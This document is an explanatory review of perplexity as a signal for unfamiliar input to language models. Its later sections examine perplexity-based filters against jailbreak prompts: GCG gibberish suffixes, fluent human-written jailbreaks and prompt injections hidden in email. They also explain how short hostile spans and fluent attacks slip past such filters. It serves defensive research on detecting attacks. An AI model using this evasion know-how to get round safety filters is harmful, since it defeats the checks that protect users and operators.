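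$$\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}c(g_i)\right)$$

The correlation between this score and perplexity was −0.69, so better-covered text tended to have lower perplexity. But this was calculated from only 12 points, each an average over one version of the dataset. Even if the points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.91 to −0.19. Averages also tend to correlate more strongly than individual items, so the correlation is probably weaker for the individual prompts that a filter must classify.

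The coverage score can mislead because it is an average. If one 6-gram in a statement occurs 10,000 times and nine others never occur, the score is 1,000, the same as if all ten occurred 1,000 times. Typing errors also break up 6-grams and raise perplexity at the same time, so adding them to the text would produce a correlation between coverage and perplexity even if perplexity reflected little more than spelling.

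Perplexity can also reflect how common the individual words are. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) compared surprisal, the negative log-probability of a word, with the word's rarity in the training data of Pythia-70M, a very small model. The correlation peaked at 0.95 after 128 training steps, when surprisal ranked words almost entirely by frequency. A model at that stage could assign low perplexity to a new combination of common words and high perplexity to a passage of rare words that was repeated often in training.

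### Low perplexity does not identify training texts

Membership inference means trying to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest method guesses that texts with low log-perplexity were in it. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested this method on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They compared excerpts from the Pile's training set with excerpts from its test set, which the models had not seen. They also tested a likelihood ratio with another language model as the background model.

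The table gives AUROCs for telling training texts from unseen ones with the largest model. The last column uses only unseen texts that shared at most 20% of their 7-grams with the training data.

| Source | Likelihood ratio | Perplexity | Perplexity, low overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.579 | 0.516 | 0.666 |
| Web pages | 0.582 | 0.516 | 0.574 |
| Medical papers | 0.559 | 0.506 | 0.780 |
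| Scientific preprints | 0.555 | 0.527 | 0.787 |
| GitHub code | 0.559 | 0.678 | 0.878 |

Outside GitHub, perplexity was close to guessing at separating training texts from ordinary unseen texts from the same source. It worked better when the unseen texts had less in common with the training data. Its AUROC also rose, to 0.680, when the unseen texts were Wikipedia articles from August 2023 or later, long after the training data. Perplexity therefore seems to reflect resemblance to the training data more than membership in it.

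An OOD filter needs to measure resemblance to the training data, so the near-chance results do not count against perplexity as a filter. A further experiment by Duan and colleagues is less encouraging. They replaced between 1 and 25 tokens in training texts with random ones, then tested the altered texts against perplexity thresholds that wrongly classified 1%, 5% or 10% of unseen texts as training texts. None of the altered texts passed any threshold, even with only one token replaced. A single random token made a text the model had otherwise seen word for word look less familiar than ordinary unseen text.

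It is hard to detect whether a text was in the training data, partly because large models usually see each document about once, which leaves little trace. Pooling many texts helps, as it did in the typicality tests on images. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that membership inference works on language models only when a test combines several documents. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that attacks can succeed if they train additional reference models, but these attacks require far more computation than perplexity does.

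Repetition also makes training texts easier to recognise. *No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) studied contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, by fine-tuning Pythia models on sets that included 1, 5 or 10 copies of each leaked question. It mainly tested CDD, which samples many answers and checks whether they are nearly identical. CDD failed in most conditions, while perplexity did better.

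When fine-tuning a 410-million-parameter model adjusted only a small set of added weights, perplexity classified school mathematics questions as leaked or clean with an accuracy of 0.58 if the training data contained one copy of each leaked question, and 0.78 if it contained ten. When fine-tuning adjusted the whole model, accuracy was 1.00 with one copy. For programming problems with one copy, accuracy was 0.53 when fine-tuning adjusted only the added weights and 0.64 when it adjusted the whole model. Training went through the data three times, so the model was trained on each copy three times.

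The lowest of these accuracies may reflect little more than chance. Sela used the best threshold for each method, and for CDD chose it on the test examples themselves. With 100 leaked and 100 clean questions, even random scores would give an average accuracy of about 0.54 if the threshold were chosen that way. The test also compares leaked questions with clean ones of the same kind. Without this comparison, a low perplexity could simply mean that a question is easy to predict.

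### Truthfulness probes on rewritten statements

The check on OLMo was a preliminary to the main experiment by Haller and colleagues, which concerns errors. They wanted to know whether a model's internal distinction between true and false statements survives changes of wording. They altered statements in five ways:

- adding one to five typing errors
- inserting stray punctuation at intervals of 5 to 25 characters
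- changing the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character
- negating the statement, which reverses whether it is true
- translating it into French or Spanish

They then trained and tested a new probe on each altered version of a dataset. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true. Because each version had its own probe, a falling AUROC suggests that the information has become harder to extract, not just that an old probe no longer fits. They also asked the model directly whether each statement was correct.

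On the original simple statements, Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with every method, and this fell as perplexity rose. The researchers summarised the decline by the slope of a line fitted to AUROC against average perplexity. Some of the slopes for their non-linear probe were:

| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
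| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −1.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |

The last three datasets pair questions with possible answers. One of them, MMLU, covers 57 school, university and professional subjects. The decline appears in most models but hardly at all in Gemma. The sizes of the slopes are hard to interpret. The paper calls them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor cannot be steeper than −1. The paper also uses each model's own perplexity to measure how far the text has moved, so a model whose perplexity rises less with typing errors may show a steeper slope for the same loss of accuracy.

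Translation is a clear exception to the pattern. It did not measurably raise the perplexity of the simple statements under Llama 3.1 8B, but it lowered the probe's AUROC more than the small change in perplexity would suggest, so a perplexity filter would miss that loss.

Perplexity is also a poor guide to how accurately a model answers questions in different subjects. Haller and colleagues list the perplexity and benchmark accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B for each MMLU subject. Its accuracy averages 73% in the 14 subjects with perplexities above 15, but 58% in the 15 subjects with perplexities below 9. College mathematics has a perplexity of 6.5 and an accuracy of 33%, while marketing has a perplexity of 15.4 and an accuracy of 90%. Mathematical questions use predictable language but are difficult to answer. A perplexity threshold that works for different wordings of one question could therefore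 be misleading when a service receives questions on many subjects.

In the study, subjects with low perplexity were not more robust to rewriting. High school US history had a perplexity of 6.3 and a slope of −1.80, while electrical engineering had a perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of −0.20. However, the probe's AUROC for electrical engineering started at only 0.64, so it had little room to fall.

### Perplexity and the choice of prompt

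In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) found that perplexity can help in choosing between wordings of the same task. They wrote a few prompts for each task and expanded each set to about 100 or more by paraphrasing and translation. They computed the perplexity of each prompt together with the text to be classified, averaged it over 1,000 examples, and compared the average with the model's performance on the task.

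The results below are Spearman rank correlations between perplexity and accuracy for two large models of the time. A negative value means that prompts with lower perplexity tended to produce higher accuracy.

| Task | OPT 175B | BLOOM 176B |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.81 | −0.44 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.18 | −0.51 |
| Encyclopaedia topics | −0.42 | −0.21 |
| Emotions | −0.32 | −0.55 |
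| Grammatical correctness | −0.02 | −0.26 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.20 | −0.14 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.23 | −0.03 |

Most correlations are negative, but their strength varies greatly, and two for OPT are positive. On film reviews, higher perplexity also correlated with a higher probability for the correct answer (0.40).

Choosing prompts by low perplexity improved accuracy only slightly. The three prompts with the lowest perplexity outperformed the average handwritten prompt by an average of 1.8 percentage points for OPT and 2.3 for BLOOM. For BLOOM on AG News, they scored 12.5 points below it, even though the correlation there was −0.44.

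Gonen and colleagues interpret low perplexity as a sign that the model has seen similar prompts. They could not confirm this directly, because only 9 of their 108 AG News prompts appeared word for word in OPT's training data. They also studied only reasonable English descriptions of each task, so the correlations apply to differences among sensible prompts, which are much smaller than the difference between a sensible prompt and gibberish.

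### Deciding which outputs to withhold

Ren and colleagues also used output perplexity for what they call selective generation, in which the system shows only the outputs predicted to be good. They tested this with their summarisation and translation models.

For the summariser, people rated 100 summaries from each of four datasets on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers measured agreement between these ratings and perplexity with Kendall's $\tau$. This is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. (Versions of the measure treat ties differently.)

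Perplexity was a modest guide to summary quality on BBC articles, the training source, where $\tau$ was 0.256. Without ties, the summary with lower perplexity would be the better one in about 63% of pairs. Perplexity was nearly useless on casual chats, where $\tau$ fell to 0.068, or about 53% of pairs under the same assumption.

The researchers then added an OOD score, the relative Mahalanobis distance. They converted both scores into percentile ranks and summed them. An output at the 40th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for distance gets 135, while one at the 80th and 20th gets 100, so the system withholds the first output before the second. Agreement with quality changed as follows:

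| Score | Summaries, BBC only | Summaries, all datasets | Translations, training source only | Translations, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| OOD score | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Combined | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.321 | 0.361 |

The OOD score here uses output embeddings for summaries and input embeddings for translations. For translation, an automatic measure replaces human ratings. Combining the scores helped when the data came from several sources but made little difference otherwise.

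Correlations pooled across datasets also need careful interpretation. In the summarisation results, the OOD score was almost uncorrelated with quality among BBC summaries, but had a correlation of 0.385 across all datasets. This higher correlation could come largely from the score separating out chats and forum stories, which the model summarised badly. That is useful for a service that receives all these kinds of text, but less so for choosing among outputs of the same kind. For translation, the combined score removed the worst-translated sources first and kept the legal texts, which the model translated well, until near the end.

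### A failure on easily predicted text

Models can also fail when the required text is not especially improbable. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added simple restrictions to ordinary questions, such as not using commas. The answers became much shorter and left out useful content. Across seven instruction-tuned models, comprehensiveness ratings fell by an average of 17% to 48%.

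One possible explanation is that detailed prose without commas is too unusual for the models to write. To test this, the researchers had each model write a normal answer first and then rewrite it under the restriction. They computed the perplexity of the answers, given the question, using the base model from before instruction tuning:

| Model | Normal answer | Direct restricted answer | Rewritten answer |
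|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

The rewritten answers kept 96% of the normal length for Llama and 91% for Mistral, and their perplexity was only 1.15 and 1.51 times that of normal answers. The researchers conclude that improbable text was not the main cause of the collapse, and that the models had failed to plan a full answer. This is convincing for Llama, but for Qwen the perplexity ratio was 2.54 and the rewritten answers kept only 59% of the normal length, so unusual text may have contributed. The paper also states that the short answers were no more probable than the full ones, but its own results show that this is not true of Mistral.

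These figures concern answers, so they do not show whether the prompts were unfamiliar. The base models showed no systematic decline under the same restrictions, which suggests that instruction tuning caused the problem. Requests to avoid commas may be rare in instruction data even if the base model predicts comma-free prose well. Perplexity under a base model would be a poor way to detect that kind of unfamiliarity.

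### OOD scores as hallucination detectors

A model can also answer standard test questions incorrectly even when they are familiar. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza et al., 2026) adapts two OOD scores from image classification to detect hallucinations, which it defines as incorrect answers. It treats each generated token as a classifier's choice among all tokens in the vocabulary.

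The score called fDBD measures how close the model was to choosing a different token. Let $z$ be the model's final internal vector, and let $w_v$ and $b_v$ be the weights and bias that turn it into a score for token $v$. If $\hat c$ is the highest-scoring token, the approximate distance to the point where $c$ would overtake it is

$$\tilde D(z,c)=\frac{|(w_{\hat c}-w_c)^Tz+b_{\hat c}-b_c|}{\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c\rVert}$$

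The numerator equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities, so the score is closely related to perplexity. The method divides the distance by how far $z$ is from an estimate of the average training vector, then averages over alternative tokens and over the answer. Small distances suggest an error. The other score, NCI, measures how well $z$ lines up with the weights of the highest-scoring token.

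The AUROCs for separating wrong answers from right ones were:

| Model and test | Output perplexity | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, common sense | 0.632 | 0.661 | 0.692 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, school mathematics | 0.696 | 0.763 | 0.764 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, algebra | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.762 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, common sense | 0.619 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, school mathematics | 0.715 | 0.758 | 0.772 |
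| Qwen 2.5 7B, algebra | 0.717 | 0.782 | 0.782 |

Perplexity was better than guessing but worse than either adapted score. Liu and colleagues note that the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long. None of the scores detects every confident mistake, which fits the proof described earlier that wrong output can have low perplexity.

The researchers calculated these scores with a point derived from the model's weights, which is zero for Llama, instead of the average training vector used originally. The scores therefore do not measure distance from the training data in this experiment. The replacement worked better than an average computed from the common-sense training questions, with an AUROC of 0.661 for NCI instead of 0.628. The results are evidence that the model's uncertainty helps to predict errors, not that the questions it gets wrong are unfamiliar.

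### What might explain the correlations

A correlation between perplexity and errors does not show that unfamiliarity causes the errors. In the study by Gonen and colleagues, prompts for translating single words worked better and had lower perplexity when the words were in quotation marks. For OPT, the correlation between perplexity and performance was between −0.44 and −0.48 across nine languages, but only between −0.28 and −0.38 among prompts with quotation marks. The quotation marks may help by making clear where the answer should begin, whether or not the model has often seen such prompts.

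The rewriting experiments come closer to a causal test, because the researchers changed the statements. But a typing error makes the text rarer and also splits words into different tokens, and it may remove information needed to recognise a name. To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes a particular style of writing, then test both on the same statements.

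*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) proposes a test of which tokens account for differences in perplexity. The test uses pairs of prompts, one correct and one incorrect, that differ in a few decisive tokens. It divides the sum of the absolute differences in perplexity at those tokens by the total difference between the prompts. A low share means that most of the difference comes from other parts of the text. The same approach could show whether a filter flagged a prompt for its unusual request or for a misspelt word.

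## Tests of perplexity filters on jailbreak prompts

Some jailbreaks are gibberish that a program found by trial and error, and others are fluent stories or instructions that a person wrote. In these tests, perplexity filters score the prompt, not the model's answer. They catch nearly all of the gibberish but almost none of the fluent text. They also flag some harmless prompts, and most research since 2023 has focused on reducing those false alarms or catching less obviously strange attacks.

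### Why optimised suffixes score high

The early tests all used GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It appends a suffix, often 20 tokens long, to a harmful request. A program repeatedly replaces tokens in the suffix and keeps changes that make the model more likely to comply. The search does not select for readable text, so the suffix is usually a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and bits of code.

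Such a jumble is very hard to predict. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and predicts the suffix no better than chance. Each suffix token then has a loss (negative log-probability) of 10.8. If the request has 12 tokens with an average loss of 4, its perplexity is 55 on its own and about 3,900 with the suffix. The increase is so large because the suffix makes up most of the prompt.

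### A threshold on GPT-2 perplexity

Alon and Kamfonas (2023) ran the first test of perplexity filters on jailbreak prompts in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*. They computed perplexity with GPT-2 and generated 1,407 GCG prompts by attacking Vicuna, an open chat model. They also collected 79 human-written jailbreaks for GPT-4. They compared these with about 175,000 harmless prompts, including reading-comprehension questions, programming tasks, instruction datasets and 6,994 messages from people's conversations with GPT-4.

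Nearly 90% of the machine-made prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all those that counted as real attacks were above 200. The only prompts below 200 still ended in the search's starting text, a row of 20 exclamation marks, and had perplexities below 18. The researchers ignored them because they did not work as attacks, but they show that strange text can have low perplexity, like the run of 100 heads in the coin example.

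To compare filters, Alon and Kamfonas used the F2 score, a combination of precision and recall that gives recall more weight. If a filter catches $TP$ attacks, misses $FN$ and raises $FP$ false alarms, the score is

$$F_2=\frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP+4\,FN+FP}$$

A missed attack therefore costs as much as four false alarms. The best single threshold was 997, or practically 1,000. The researchers also trained a classifier made of many small decision trees, which used both the perplexity and the number of tokens in the prompt. The F2 scores on the test set were:

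| Filter | All attacks | Machine-made attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

Flagging a prompt only if it has high perplexity and is fairly long removes most of the false alarms, because the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were mostly short. GCG prompts are longer because they contain a complete request and a long suffix.

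Nearly all the machine-made attacks had a perplexity above 400, so the published F2 score at that threshold implies roughly 260 false alarms among some 26,000 harmless test prompts, or 1%. About four in ten alarms would then be false. The classifier's published scores imply only about one false alarm in the whole test set.

These error rates may not hold for a real service. About two thirds of the harmless prompts came from one instruction dataset, and only 4% were messages that people typed to a chatbot. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that data closer to real use would be better.

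Some harmless prompts had perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks. High scores occurred with:

- single words and short phrases, which give the model little or no context
- text in languages other than English
- computer code and mathematical expressions
- misspelt English and unusual symbols

Messages such as "yes", "continue" and "389" had no valid perplexity because GPT-2 encodes each as a single token, with no earlier token to predict it from. A filter needs a separate rule for such messages, which are common in conversation. It could score them together with the preceding turns, but the score would then describe the conversation rather than the message.

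### Jailbreaks written by people

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 working machine-made attacks in the test set and none of the 23 human-written ones. More training examples would probably not have helped much, because the human-written jailbreaks had about the same perplexities and lengths as many ordinary prompts. People usually write jailbreaks in normal sentences so that the model will understand them.

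A more recent audit, *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), had the same result. It tested six defences on six open models with 14 billion to 35 billion parameters. The 100 jailbreaks came from more than 40 public sources and were not adapted to any of the defences. They included role-play, invented characters and hypothetical scenarios. The perplexity filter flagged none of them in 3,000 test records.

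That result is less surprising than it may seem, because Pratap and colleagues define the jailbreaks they study as fluent text with ordinary perplexity, which a filter for high perplexity should miss by definition. The 3,000 records also come from only 100 prompts. If those prompts were a random sample of public jailbreaks, zero detections would still be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%. The audit is good evidence that public jailbreaks can be fluent, but it does not measure what share of all jailbreaks are fluent.

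*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports the same division for instructions hidden in emails. A perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an automated attack that produces unreadable text, but poorly against one that produces readable text. The paper also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can cause false alarms. This matters for an assistant that reads email, because ordinary emails often contain web addresses.

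A lower threshold cannot solve this problem, because it would also flag ordinary prompts that resemble fluent jailbreaks. The next section covers detectors that search prompt embeddings for unusual content instead.

### Averaging over tokens hides short anomalies

Even gibberish can pass a filter if it is only a small part of a prompt. Suppose that a prompt has 100 tokens, of which 95 have a loss of 3 and five have a loss of 10. The average loss is

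$$\frac{95\times3+5\times10}{100}=3.35$$

Suppose a 100-token prompt contains 95 tokens with a loss of 3 nats each and five strange tokens with a loss of 10 each. Its perplexity is 28.5, compared with 20.1 if all 100 tokens had a loss of 3. Ordinary prompts easily differ in perplexity by that much, so a filter could miss the five strange tokens even though each is about 1,100 times less probable than its neighbours.

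A windowed filter, which scores short pieces of the prompt separately, is more sensitive, but its scores depend on the window length and where the boundaries fall. If the five strange tokens fall within one 10-token window, the average loss there is 6.5 and the perplexity is 665. If a boundary splits them three and two, the window with three has a perplexity of only 164. A 20-token window containing all five would have a perplexity of 116.

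A filter that scores a prompt in windows is more likely to raise a false alarm on a long prompt, because it uses the highest window score and each additional window is another chance to exceed the threshold. If an ordinary window exceeds the threshold 1% of the time, independently of the others, a harmless prompt with 50 windows triggers a false alarm about 40% of the time. A higher threshold reduces these alarms but makes the filter less sensitive in short prompts.

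*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested both kinds of filter on five open chat models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. Each model scored the prompts sent to it. The researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. For the windowed filter, they used the highest perplexity of any 10-token window in those requests. All the AdvBench requests therefore pass both filters, and only the added suffix can trigger an alarm.

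The windowed filter caught every GCG prompt on all five models. The ordinary filter caught every one on four models and let 1% through on the fifth. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% of the time on Guanaco, the two models used to create the suffix.

To measure false alarms, the researchers ran the filters on harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test set. The shares flagged were:

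| Scoring model | Whole prompt | 10-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11% | 15% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 3% | 4% |
| Guanaco | 6% | 16% |
| ChatGLM | 4% | 2% |
| MPT-Chat | 8% | 7% |
| Average | 6% | 9% |

Using windows nearly tripled the false positive rate with Guanaco but lowered it with ChatGLM, even though the test prompts and the rule for setting the threshold were the same. Anyone who changes the scoring model therefore has to measure the false positive rate again.

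The average false alarm rates are also several times the rate of about 1% implied by the GPT-2 test at a threshold of 400. The two tests used different scoring models and different harmless prompts, and the AdvBench thresholds were not based on harmless prompts' scores. Thresholds that were could have produced fewer false alarms, perhaps without missing many GCG attacks, since the attacks scored so high.

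The researchers call it "untenable" to reject one harmless query in ten. They suggest using perplexity to choose which prompts get further checks, or as one sign among several that a user is malicious. They also tested attackers who knew about the filter. With the search methods available in 2023, only about 20% of these attacks passed the windowed filter, and at that pass rate they worked about as well as making the harmful request directly.

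Some systems still use windowed perplexity filters to detect gibberish. *SCI-Defense (2026)*, a system for detecting texts written to manipulate AI search rankings, uses GPT-2 to measure perplexity in 10-token windows, so that a long, natural description cannot hide a short hostile string by lowering the average. A separate component looks for manipulative persuasion, but the system also needs the perplexity filter because gibberish contains no persuasion.

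### Labelling individual tokens

Instead of choosing a window length in advance, a filter can try to find where the gibberish starts and ends. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, give every token a label $c_i$, which is 0 for normal text and 1 for part of an attack. Let $p_{0,i}$ be the probability that the scoring model gives to token $i$. For attack text, they assume that all printable tokens are equally likely, so $p_{1,i}$ is 1 divided by the number of such tokens. The method chooses the labels that minimise

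$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[(1-c_i)\log p_{0,i}+c_i\log p_{1,i}\big]+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|c_{i+1}-c_i|+\mu\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i$$

The first sum favours whichever explanation gives each token the higher probability. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ each time the label changes, because optimised suffixes usually form one continuous stretch. The last sum makes attack labels more or less likely overall, depending on $\mu$. The main experiment used $\lambda = 20$ and $\mu = -1$, which slightly favours attack labels.

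Suppose there are 50,000 printable tokens, so the attack explanation gives each token a loss of 10.8. A rare name in the middle of a normal sentence might have a loss of 15. Labelling it as an attack would reduce the total by 15 − 10.8 + 1 = 5.2, but the two label changes this requires would add 40 to it. The method therefore treats the name as normal text.

Suppose the prompt ends in a run of tokens with a loss of 13 each. (A model can do worse than chance on gibberish because it gives most of the probability to more sensible tokens.) Labeling one of these tokens as an attack reduces the total by about 3.2, but the single change of label adds a penalty of 20. Six such tokens reduce the total by 19.1, which is not enough to offset the penalty. Seven reduce it by 22.3, so the method labels all seven as an attack. The penalty thus determines how much evidence the method needs before it labels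 a stretch of text as an attack.

This method is a form of the likelihood ratio from earlier sections, with a uniform distribution as the model of unusual text. A uniform distribution is a poor model of unusual text in general, but it suits a filter meant to detect gibberish and not fluent attacks.

A second version of the method calculates a probability for each label instead of choosing a single best set of labels. It also gives the probability that the prompt contains no attack tokens. That probability was 0.99997 for one plain harmful request and about $10^{-27}$ for the same request with a suffix. Both versions process the prompt with one forward and one backward pass, so their running time grows in proportion to its length. They ignore the loss of the first token, which is usually high because nothing comes before it.

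Hu and colleagues tested the method on 107 prompts with GCG suffixes and 107 plain requests. It classified every prompt correctly, even with the smallest version of GPT-2, which can run without a graphics processor. It also found 98% of the attack tokens, and 89% of the tokens it marked belonged to an attack.

This test was easy because the plain requests were all in ordinary English, with no code, mathematics or other languages, which are the main sources of false alarms. Even for such requests, zero errors in 107 is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 3%. The researchers note that the method relies on attack text having high perplexity and forming continuous stretches, and may need revision if attacks change.

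### Detecting a change partway through a prompt

Attackers can also make hostile prompts fluent enough to pass both ordinary and windowed perplexity filters. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, instead look for automated attacks by tracking how uncertain the model is about each next token. Their detector raises an alarm if the uncertainty stays high for long enough.

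They measure uncertainty by entropy. If $p(v)$ is the probability that the next token is $v$, given everything before position $t$, the entropy there is

$$H_t=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Perplexity depends on the probability of the token that comes next, while entropy depends on the probabilities of all possible next tokens and can be computed without knowing which one follows. Entropy is 2.08 if eight tokens are equally likely, whichever one follows, and 0 if one token is certain. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that automatically generated suffixes often raise the entropy for many tokens in a row, even when the perplexity of the whole prompt is ordinary.

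What counts as high entropy depends on the model and the application. The detector therefore uses the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places before every user's message, as a baseline. It works as follows:

1. Compute the entropy at each token of the system prompt, and take the median, $\hat\mu_0$.
2. Find how far each of these entropies is from the median, take the median of those distances and multiply it by 1.4826. The result, $\hat\sigma_0$, estimates the standard deviation but is less sensitive to a few extreme values.
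3. For each token of the user's message, compute the standardised entropy $Z_t=(H_t-\hat\mu_0)/\hat\sigma_0$.
4. Add these values to a running total, which can never fall below zero:

$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t-k),\qquad W_0=0$$

5. Raise an alarm if $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

The running total is called CUSUM (cumulative sum). Statisticians have used it since the 1950s to detect lasting changes in a series of measurements. A positive $k$ makes the total grow more slowly, but $k$ is 0 in the main experiments.

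As an example, suppose that the system prompt has entropies of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 4.5. The median is 2.0. The distances from it are 1.0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 2.5, with a median of 0.5, so $\hat\sigma_0$ is 0.74. A user's message of five tokens might then give the following values, with $k=0$ and $h=4$:

| Token | Entropy | Standardised | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.4 | −0.81 | 0 |
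| 3 | 3.2 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.35 | 2.97 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.89 | 4.86 |

The alarm sounds at the fifth token. The total was last at zero after the second token, so the detector estimates that the suffix began at the third. Three fairly high entropies in a row cause the alarm, though none of them is extreme and the system prompt contains a higher one. After a single spike of 3, three tokens at −1 would bring the total back to zero.

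### Results on prompts matched for perplexity

The test set contained 1,012 attacks from five automated methods, most of them designed to produce fluent text, and 1,012 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts came from a multilingual set of questions and a large instruction dataset. Alshaalan and Rodrigues selected them so that their perplexities had about the same distribution as those of three kinds of fluent attack. They repeated this for six models and used each model to score its own prompts. The AUROCs were:

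| Model | Perplexity | Best windowed perplexity | Change-point detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The matching guarantees that ordinary perplexity will perform close to guessing, so the 0.46 doesn't estimate how well it works on normal traffic. The useful comparison is between the other two detectors, which can use the positions of improbable or uncertain tokens in the prompt. The change-point detector was clearly better on LLaMA-2-7B, the two were equal on Qwen2.5-7B, and windowed perplexity was better on Vicuna-7B. The best window length ranged from 1 to 15 tokens across models.

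The results were similar when measured by F1 score. On LLaMA-2-7B, the change-point detector scored 0.82 and the best windowed filter scored 0.74. A filter that flagged every prompt would score 0.67 on this balanced test set.

When Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied the same running total to each token's loss (the quantity that perplexity averages) instead of its entropy, the AUROC on LLaMA-2-7B rose from 0.88 to 0.92 and the F1 from 0.82 to 0.87. The improvement over windowed perplexity therefore seems to come mainly from adding up evidence over a stretch of text of any length, rather than from using entropy. The researchers kept entropy for their main detector because it fits their system-prompt baseline.

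The detector was also better than the windowed filters at locating the attack within the prompt. On LLaMA-2-7B, about 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks flagged only inside the suffix, and the other 20% were harmless prompts. For the windowed filters, attacks flagged only inside the suffix made up between 17% and 46% of flagged prompts. Knowing where a suffix starts could let a system remove it or show it to a reviewer.

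The change-point detector's advantage over windowed perplexity largely disappeared on unfamiliar attacks. The detector needs no training, but it does need a threshold $h$, which the researchers chose using examples of attacks. When they left one kind of attack out of that step and then tested on it, the average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49 for the change-point detector and between 0.47 and 0.51 for windowed perplexity. These scores are much lower partly because each test had far fewer attacks than harmless prompts. The comparison slightly favoured windowed perplexity because it used the best window length for each test.

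The change-point detector also raises too many false alarms to block prompts by itself. In a smaller experiment with matched perplexities, it caught 84% of attacks and flagged 29% of harmless prompts at the threshold with the best F1. The 15-token windowed filter caught 82% and flagged 37%. With harmless prompts whose perplexities were about three times as high, the change-point detector flagged 18% of them and the windowed filter flagged 99%. The researchers chose new thresholds for each condition, so these results do not show what would happen if a service set a threshold and its traffic then changed.

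The detector may be more useful for deciding when to run a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled examples to judge whether a prompt is safe. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on 17,297 prompts, including 724 attacks. Using the detector to send only suspicious prompts to the first version of Meta's LLaMA Guard avoided 42% of the calls to that model. Recall fell from 85% to 82%, but precision rose from 77% to 81%. Windowed perplexity avoided 18% of the calls at a similar F1, and ordinary perplexity avoided almost none. The harmless prompts in this test again had unusually high perplexities, which put the perplexity filters at a disadvantage.

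All six models are old by late-2026 standards. LLaMA 2 and Vicuna date from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, and none of the versions tested has more than 14 billion parameters. The results may not apply to current models or to the attacks that work on them. The detector also needs the model's token probabilities, which outsiders often cannot get for commercial models. Alshaalan and Rodrigues designed the detector for automated suffixes added to a user's message, and they leave attacks in other positions or in retrieved documents to future work.

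### Filters in deployed software

NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes two perplexity filters in NeMo Guardrails, the company's software for adding safety checks to applications that use language models. Both filters use GPT-2 Large to compute perplexity, and developers have to switch them on. *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, NVIDIA's tutorial for the same software, describes them as faster and cheaper than asking a language model whether each prompt is safe.

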